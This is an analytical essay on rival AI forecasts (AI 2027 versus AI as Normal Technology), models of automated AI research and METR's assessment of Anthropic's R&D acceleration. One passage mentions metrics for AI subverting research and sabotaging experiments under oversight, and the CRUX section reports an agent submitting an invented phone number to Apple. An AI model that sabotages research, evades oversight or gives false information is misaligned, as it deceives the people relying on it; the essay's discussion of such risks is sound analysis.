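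In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier, partly because the length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo estimated that it doubled about every four months instead of every five and a half. That was an ordinary update on new evidence, but he was also so impressed by one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the date about six months earlier. The model's measured performance was already included in the trend, so he may have counted some of the same evidence twice.

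In August the project was encouraged that three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder. But he had chosen the assumptions for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at the results first. Three months later they changed their minds again, mainly because of METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how Christiano and others also reconsidered their dates after the report came out, while many skeptics remained. METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at about two, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If later measurements fall near the bottom of that range, everyone who relied on the report will have to shift their forecasts to later dates at the same time.

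## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: the search for a prediction that separates them

When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it had no rival forecast to compare it with, although a rival view had appeared two weeks after the scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his regular co-author Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society much as electricity and the internet did, over decades. They and the *AI 2027* team disagree greatly about the long run. But when members of both camps spent two days looking for a nearer-term event on which they strongly disagreed, they couldn't find one.

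### Where the two views conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI ability to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organizations, laws and customs adapt. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the invention, and code editors with built-in AI are the product. The early adopters are people who make simple apps with AI. Adaptation would come when companies stop selling one program to hundreds of customers and start making software for a single team or person.

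Many of the limits on speed come from regulation, liability and the habits of organizations, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor write little about automating AI research, the turning point of *AI 2027*.

Narayanan expects the slowest step in any process to set the pace. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work on a project 50 times as fast, while people do the other 20 percent at their old speed. The project then takes about 0.22 of the original time (0.2 + 0.8/50), which makes it 4.6 times as fast. However fast the AI gets at its share, the project can't become more than five times as fast.

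Kokotajlo replied to this argument when he debated Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast in 2025. He agreed that bottlenecks are real, but expected very capable AI to find ways around them, as the best people already do. By his rough estimate, SpaceX gets things done five times as fast as Boeing. He thought AI that surpassed the best people at everything could transform the economy in about a year, especially if the US and Chinese governments cut regulation for fear of losing to each other.

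| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Superintelligence follows within about a year | Bottlenecks outside the AI prevent this |
| How long does AI take to transform the economy? | About a year after superintelligence | Decades |
| How far can AI surpass skilled people? | Far, in many fields | Far at tasks like chess, only slightly at most others |
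| What will the world look like in 2030? | Probably transformed | Some jobs transformed, no large-scale replacement |

The estimates of a year and several decades cannot both be right, so the two views are strictly rivals. But the year in *AI 2027* begins only when superintelligence arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

Current business behavior also does little to separate the two views. Narayanan cited a case in which a court made Air Canada pay after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. He expects such liability to keep companies careful. Kokotajlo agreed that companies are careful now, but predicted that politicians would override them once superintelligence existed and China was using it.

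Narayanan and Kapoor also make a separate argument about safety. They wrote in May 2026 that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adapt. To counter misuse, they rely on society's ability to strengthen its defenses. They have called their worldview coherent enough that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about all of it, but they also accept that someone could agree with them about the economy and not about safety. A forecaster should therefore treat their economic and safety claims as two hypotheses, since measuring how fast businesses adopt AI tests only the economic one.

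### The workshop and the joint essay

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop attended by Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term points on which the camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

Carlini then drafted a statement of what the camps agreed on, and both revised it until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it concerns strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work top humans can do, at least as well and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI would be a more or less normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a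 decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is a clear test of their view, but it could take ten years to resolve.

They also agreed on several expectations for the next few years:

- AI might match or beat human experts on all the prominent benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.
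- In early 2029 people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

The *AI 2027* team agreed to the last two "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, points out that the *AI 2027* team based its early predictions largely on "extrapolating straight lines". Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect those trends to change, and they predict slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly. Both camps therefore expected benchmark scores to rise quickly while the economy stayed much the same.

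That forecast has been good so far. The joint essay listed ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, among those AI might master. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, ARC Prize had verified scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup. Both camps expected this success, so it gives almost no reason to favor one view over the other.

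The economic evidence also fits both accounts. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson found ordinary growth and US unemployment below 5 percent consistent with a normal technology, but in *AI 2027* the economy looks much the same until 2028 too. In the debate, both participants predicted that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025.

One of the agreements no longer holds. In November 2026 the *AI 2027* team estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor have not published a figure, but suppose theirs is 2 percent and the other camp's is 50. The likelihood ratio would then be 25 to 1 in favor of *AI 2027* if such AI arrives in time, and 98 to 50, or about 2 to 1, in favor of the normal view if it doesn't. That would be the strong near-term disagreement the workshop was looking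 for. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not be able to tell, even afterward, whether someone had built AGI, so the two camps would first have to agree on how to recognize it.

### The case against writing a scenario

In the debate, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan what he would write if given an extra year of life to produce a counter-scenario to *AI 2027*. Narayanan described how software companies might change over the next couple of decades, but declined to describe the world as a whole. He said any one scenario would be a sample from a very broad range of possible futures, and that human choices and policies would largely decide among them.

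Narayanan and Kapoor went further in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", meaning the *AI 2027* team's. A forecaster can work out the consequences of AI step by step if its abilities determine what happens to society, but not if the consequences depend on how people and institutions respond.

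The record gives them some support. They note that the emotional effects of AI companions surprised most observers, while the wave of election manipulation many people predicted did not come. Kokotajlo's own 2021 scenario was much more accurate about technology than about society.

*AI as Normal Technology* is also meant as a prescription. Narayanan worried that *AI 2027* could encourage the arms race it describes, because countries might race for fear that their rivals would. Kokotajlo said that if he regretted the scenario on his deathbed, this would probably be why. He had gambled that a warning would do more good than harm, since the AI companies were already aiming for such a future.

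These are good reasons for wide uncertainty and for care in publishing, but a forecaster can still allow for human choice by making conditional forecasts, which estimate what would follow from each policy without predicting which one people will choose. For example, she might give large-scale job losses by 2032 a 30 percent chance if governments subsidize automation and a 5 percent chance if they don't.

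Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for measuring the present is harder to argue against, because the two camps disagree even about how quickly people are adopting AI now. The guide reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent in a year.

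Companies' own announcements can make it even harder to judge what AI can already do. In May 2026 Google announced that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied an existing system. Forecasts about what AI will do in 2028 may be impossible to score if nobody can verify claims like this one.

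The *AI 2027* team sees the lack of a counter-scenario as a deficiency. Without dated expectations, people cannot easily tell whether events support a view. The complaint is fair, though Narayanan and Kapoor do have some dated expectations. They expect no large-scale job replacement by 2030, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. But they have not named an early event that they consider unlikely and the *AI 2027* team considers likely.

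They do apply their view consistently. When interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's disappointing launch, they told the new readers that a disappointing model was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to doubt them. They announced in advance that this kind of evidence would not count either way, unlike Platt's chemistry professor, who explained each bond length only after hearing it. But this leaves whether AI spreads slowly through society as the main test of their economic argument.

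Other skeptics have made riskier predictions. Lunt predicted that AI would not outperform most coders or AI researchers by the end of 2027. In November 2026, METR reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on its coding tasks. Someone could object that those tasks don't cover a coder's whole job, but the prediction is at least specific enough to debate using such results.

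### Zero evidence or not much

Steve Newman wrote on Second Thoughts in 2026 that the two views "do not diverge" in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this meant no evidence would favor one view over the other until then, although Newman had spent much of the essay weighing such evidence. Lifland expected plenty of evidence before strong AGI, but thought it would require careful interpretation and deliberate experiments. He worried that people would not change their minds without obvious, conclusive evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the phrase to "do not diverge much".

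The added word makes a large difference. Eight independent observations that each favor the same scenario with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 multiply to about 8 to 1, while eight with a ratio of 1 leave the odds unchanged. If Newman's revised version is right, the two camps should collect many weak signposts instead of waiting for a decisive one.

Newman and Lifland's discussion of revenue shows why each camp would have to write down its probabilities before seeing the evidence. Newman put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. He called this extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low compared with what the models seemed able to do, which suggested to him that businesses were having trouble using them. Lifland thought the revenue growth suggested that many businesses were adopting AI quickly. Both readings are reasonable, and neither man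 had said beforehand what revenue he would expect if the other were right.

### The promised metrics

The joint essay ended by announcing that both camps were working on metrics that could distinguish their two futures early. A year later, they do not appear to have published a joint set. The CSET workshop led to a report on automated AI research, but the camps have mostly continued with their own measurements. The *AI 2027* team tracks revenue and how much AI speeds up AI research, as in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

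CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks, may be the closest thing to the promised metrics. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced it in April 2026 in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The team includes Newman and Narayanan, and its members have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them are from *AI 2027*.

For its first test, the CRUX team had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill out Apple's forms and pass its review. It succeeded after two errors. It lost track of where it had stored the right login details, so a person had to step in, and it gave Apple an invented phone number. The experiment cost about $1,000, with $25 going to building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest to checking the app's status.

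Both camps can find something here that fits their view, since *AI 2027* predicts that agents will become capable quickly and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be unreliable outside benchmarks. The likelihood ratio is unknown because neither camp published a probability that the agent would finish without help. Later CRUX tests, which will include automating AI research, would be more useful if someone from each camp made a forecast before each run.

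Others have proposed ways to measure what AI changes once people use it. In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra recommends tracking productivity gains and how many decisions companies hand over to AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them.

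The diffusion gap is close to the central point of dispute, since *AI 2027* implies a gap of a year or two and Narayanan and Kapoor imply decades. Nobody can start measuring it until AI can do most knowledge work, but forecasters could start earlier with a single occupation. If by 2027 AI can do nearly all of a paralegal's work, for example, they could forecast when it will actually be doing half of it. The gap would probably be unusually short in the first occupations where AI becomes this capable, because work that suits AI is also easier to hand over to it.

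### Can AI outpredict people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions to test their claim that skilled people are already close to the limit at most tasks. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

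Narayanan and Kapoor reason that computers beat people at chess because chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, whereas forecasting does not. In their view, a trained team with good data can already remove most of the avoidable error in a forecast, and the rest comes from unpredictable events. Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. They replied that they had meant people with training and tools, including AI, rather than unaided humans.

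AI had caught up with trained people at forecasting by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI came third in one season's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions that both people and machines can enter. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first win for an AI. With so few questions, though, luck has a large effect on who wins.

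A comparison of teams is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

The prediction still stands, since AI has matched trained teams without beating them. The small change from spring to summer also fits a limit. If the bots had kept gaining 20 points a year, they would have led by about five points in the summer. But one season is short, and the questions differ each season.

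In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gave a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans and a 30 percent chance that it will level off near them. He expected the answer within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no number. If they put the chance of AI going far beyond humans at 10 percent, that outcome would favor Alexander by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, or 2.8 bits, and leveling off would favor them by 3 to 1, or 1.6 bits. Either result would be much more informative than a benchmark score that both camps expect.

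They would still have to agree on what counts as a meaningful lead. Alexander made three rough guesses at the best forecasting score AI could reach. On the scale he used, an average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters score 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Suppose AI improves on the best people as much as... | AI's score | AI's forecast when a market says 50% and the event will happen |
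|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| the best human team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on the best human players | 85 | 62% |

An AI that scored 56 would beat every human team, but on such a question it would be only four points closer to the truth than the market. Alexander finds even that exciting, while Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say the lead isn't meaningful.

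The clause about tools needs clarifying too. If the human team may consult the AI it is competing against, it should be able to at least tie by copying the AI's answers. In the pilot study reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), most participants either deferred to the AI and matched it, or used it to confirm an earlier guess and did worse than the AI alone. A minority used it well enough to match or beat the prediction market Polymarket. Narayanan and Kapoor specified trained people, so Ming's minority is the relevant group, but someone would have to identify such people before the contest.

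The prediction about persuasion is harder to settle. A fair test would give people money to lose and have both AI and trained persuaders, such as experienced salespeople, try to talk them into a bad choice. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions on taxes does not test the prediction, because people can change an opinion without losing anything. Narayanan said in the debate that there is a limit to how persuasive a piece of text can be, so the test should also include long conversations, in which an AI could adapt to the person and might have more room to improve.

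### A shared miss

Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, they were wrong by the end of 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved with the help of AI.

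The AI can count as working independently even though people chose the problems. OpenAI's model had received most of its problems in a single prompt, and mathematicians get full credit for solving problems that others posed. A stronger objection is that mathematics needs no experiments. Narayanan argues that AI will be held back where new knowledge has to come from slow interaction with the real world, so the expectation may still hold for biology or medicine.

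The same miss also occurred outside the joint essay. In the comments on Lunt's predictions, Lifland had agreed that AI would probably still not produce important scientific breakthroughs at the end of 2027, except by accident.

A result that both rivals failed to predict still favors the one that gave it the higher probability. In the joint essay, both camps called independent discovery unlikely by early 2029, but "unlikely" could mean 45 percent or 5 percent. The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed, so its probability was presumably higher. Suppose the team would have given such results in mathematics by the end of 2026 an 8 percent chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have given them 2 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 4 to 1 in favor of *AI 2027*, or two bits of evidence.

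The catch-all hypothesis, that both views are wrong, may gain even more. Suppose an outsider had given each view a 45 percent chance of being right and the catch-all 10 percent, and thought the results had a 30 percent chance of occurring if the catch-all was true.

| View | Before | Probability of the results | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 45% | 8% | 48% |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | 45% | 2% | 12% |
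| Neither | 10% | 30% | 40% |

*AI 2027* becomes slightly more likely, but the chance that neither view is right quadruples. The 30 percent is the weakest figure in the table, but anyone who compared only the two named views would see a clear result in favor of *AI 2027* and miss that larger change.

When both camps get the same prediction wrong, that is also a reason to look for an auxiliary assumption they share. Both seem to have assumed that AI would start making discoveries independently at about the same time as strong AGI arrived. Instead, AI began solving famous problems while it was still poor at much ordinary work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses evidence of both from the same year: a mathematical breakthrough and AI's continuing struggle to run a business.

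A third view could account for both. It holds that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer and much more slowly elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues came close to this view when they wrote that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train an AI on. Because the view is fitted to results already known, it deserves credit only if it correctly predicts new ones.

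Its most important prediction would be about AI research. In the debate, Narayanan called AI research "a purely computational problem" and an exception to his claim that AI will do only slightly better than people at most tasks. If AI research is purely computational, the progress in mathematics makes it more likely that AI will soon automate AI research too. He and Kapoor have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. But AI researchers also have to run experiments on expensive chips and decide which experiments are worth running, and a computer can't check that decision as it can check a proof.

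## Four models of automated AI research and the evidence that could separate them

The *AI 2027* team expects progress to speed up enormously once AI takes over AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to hold it back. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) break this disagreement down into four models in *When AI Builds AI*, the report from the July 2025 workshop that also led to the two camps' joint essay. They warn that new data may not settle which model is right. Simple arithmetic supports the warning, and the evidence from late 2026 counts clearly against only one version of one model.

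### Four ways automation could go

In the explosion model, AI does a small part of the research at first and makes it perhaps 20 percent more productive. Better AI then takes over more of the work, and productivity rises to 10 times the human level, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate, but AI improves so fast that it soon masters them too, and eventually people do very little of the research.

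In the fizzle model, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the extra research doesn't yield enough improvements to keep the cycle going, and AI's abilities level off fairly early.

The third model is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science. The rule matches Narayanan's argument that the slowest step in a process sets the pace. AI might write the code and run the experiments but be unable to devise a research program or operate a data center. People would still do those tasks, however fast the rest became.

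In the expanding pie model, people keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of work that AI cannot do yet. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Toner and colleagues describe the four models as dynamics that may operate together to different degrees, so they are not strictly rivals. For example, one hard task could hold back AI research for two years, as under Amdahl's law, before progress explodes. The models conflict when a forecaster ties them to a date, for instance by asking whether people will still do essential parts of AI research at the end of 2029 and whether the pace will still be rising then.

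### Bottlenecks and missing planets

Workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress and a plateau. Both camps could explain away contrary evidence in advance. If someone who expects slow progress points out that AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can answer that the models only need better software tools. If AI then automates a growing share of research tasks, the first person can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle sooner.

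*Underdetermination at the frontier* identifies this as Duhem's problem and compares it to two episodes in astronomy in which nobody could have known beforehand which assumption to give up. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein replaced it in 1915.

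But astronomers could search for both planets. People who explain away evidence about AI can make their explanations testable too. Those who blame poor tools could predict how well models will use a computer once they have good tools, and by what date, while those who think the automated tasks were the easy ones could name a harder task that AI will still fail at in a year.

### How one speed-up fits several models

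Amdahl's law can be written as a formula. If AI can do a share *p* of the work, and does it *s* times as fast as people, then:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

If AI does half the work on a project instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the project goes twice as fast. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, the project goes ten times as fast.

An observer cannot calculate *p* from the overall speed-up alone. The table shows three ways research could be going twice as fast.

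| Share AI can do | Speed of AI on that share | Speed-up now | Speed-up if AI's share took no time | Remaining time spent on human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 90% | 2.25 times | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 99% | 2.02 times | 2 | 100 | 2% |

In the first row, AI has already sped up research as much as it can. In the last, faster AI could still speed it up another fiftyfold, which would look just like an explosion for a long time. The last column suggests distinguishing these cases by how much of the time research is held up waiting for people, which is all of it in the first row and almost none in the last.

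The difference between explosion and fizzle depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Let *r* be the number of times that quality doubles whenever the total effort to date doubles. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But software that is twice as good also supplies effort twice as fast, so:

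time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | Explosion |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Borderline |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | Fizzle |

The first doubling is identical in all three rows, so a forecaster who has seen only that doubling can fit any value of *r* to it. The rows differ only modestly for some time afterward. After 20 months, software would be about four times as good as at the start if *r* is 2, and about three times as good if *r* is 0.7. Few measures of software quality are accurate enough to distinguish these two outcomes reliably.

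The formula also applies only once AI does all the research. Until then, the pace can rise under any of the four models because AI is taking over more of the work. If AI's share grows from 10 to 50 percent and AI does its share instantly, the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 2 times by Amdahl's law. Faster progress in 2026 is therefore consistent with the fizzle model.

### What the indicators would count against

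Toner and colleagues list indicators of three kinds, covering AI's general abilities, its scores on research tasks, and what happens inside AI companies. They arrange the research tasks as a ladder:

1. software and hardware engineering, such as fixing bugs and designing chips
2. conducting experiments, including gathering and analyzing the data
3. ideation, which includes proposing experiments and working out what the results mean
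4. strategy and leadership, such as choosing a direction and setting priorities

Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Most of the data comes from the bottom two, but all four models allow AI to master those, so success there does little to distinguish the models. Evidence from the top rungs may not arrive until shortly before full automation. They therefore suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

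They don't match their indicators to the four models one by one, but most of the matches are fairly clear.

| Indicator | Possible result | Model it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | It keeps growing | None |
| Ideation and strategy | AI does them as well as leading researchers | Amdahl's law |
| "Messy" tasks, with vague goals or much context | AI stays poor at them for years | Explosion |
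| Learning new skills on the job | AI learns as readily as people | Expanding pie |
| Tasks that make up AI research | No new tasks appear for people as AI takes over old ones | Expanding pie |
| Pace of research progress | It slows as automation spreads | Explosion |
| Pace of research progress | It keeps rising long after AI does nearly all the work | Fizzle |
| Use of computing power | Most of it goes to experiments designed by AI | Amdahl's law |
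| Hiring | Companies replace engineers with research scientists | Explosion, weakly |

The hiring row is weak because, in an explosion, AI could sideline staff before companies changed whom they hire. Another indicator, the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases, mostly affects how far to trust the other indicators. If the gap widens, outsiders are testing increasingly outdated models.

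*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes more metrics. One is how researchers divide their time, which could show whether people are waiting for AI or AI is waiting for people. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of staff. If people are the bottleneck, companies should keep spending a great deal on them. A capital share approaching 100 percent would therefore count against both Amdahl's law and the expanding pie, though it would not separate explosion from fizzle.

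Some of their metrics measure danger and do little to show which model is right. For example, they want companies to count the times an AI subverts the research process, and to test whether company oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that their proposal does not specify when automation becomes excessive. A company could therefore report every metric without ever having to act.

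Staff surveys are easier to collect but hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* discusses what a survey result would mean if it were true, and asks Anthropic how it worded the question and how long people spent answering.

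### Inside Anthropic

METR staff later worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the estimate that led the *AI 2027* team to change its dates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the details. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares the present pace with that between March 2024 and October 2025.

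The public part of METR's case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| How METR measured the pace | Present pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
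| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of it. Lifland and colleagues derived their figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution from this guess, apparently by raising 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. With all developers' models, it gives 1.3, which would not be very surprising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this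 year.

Human researchers can also cause a jump in capabilities. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The faster pace clearly continues only when internal models are included.

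It is also unclear how AI could have contributed so much. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August. If that share took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) adds that overall progress also depends on computing power and data, so research work must speed up far more than overall progress. If progress grows with the square root of research work, making progress 1.7 times as fast requires work to go 2.9 times as fast. The 74 percent that Claude did not lead would then have to go more than twice as fast. AI might help people that much, but nobody outside the company can check.

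### The redactions

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public. METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would most need to choose among the four models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but readers cannot see where or how hard METR looked.

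Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of the data, which limits how much they can learn. Suppose the hidden data favor a large speed-up by 100 to 1, but a reader thinks METR would report a large speed-up 80 percent of the time if there was one and 20 percent of the time if there wasn't. A report of a large speed-up then gives that reader a likelihood ratio of only 4. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

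Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Chan and colleagues had listed the balance between the two among the main things to find out about automated research.

The company's statements show why the exact measure matters. Its public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

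The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July already had, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. With uncertainty running from 1.3 to 3, the company has a lot of room to decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

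### Tasks that a computer can check

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR reported from new measurements that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

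Designing a useful test belongs on the third rung of the ladder. Amdahl's law and the expanding pie would both predict this result, and Kapoor said he was not surprised. But it doesn't contradict the explosion model, in which AI also reaches the upper rungs last. Someone would have to repeat the test in a year to find out whether the bottleneck lasts.

Epoch AI had found a similar pattern. Progress accelerated on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, though it had too little earlier data to be sure.

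Even on tasks that a computer can check, a single measurement can be very uncertain. In January Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. METR then measured one new model at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95 percent interval for the new measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval is barely above the previous best model's result of about five hours, and the top is far above the January range, so the measurement alone was weak evidence about how fast AI was improving.

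### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

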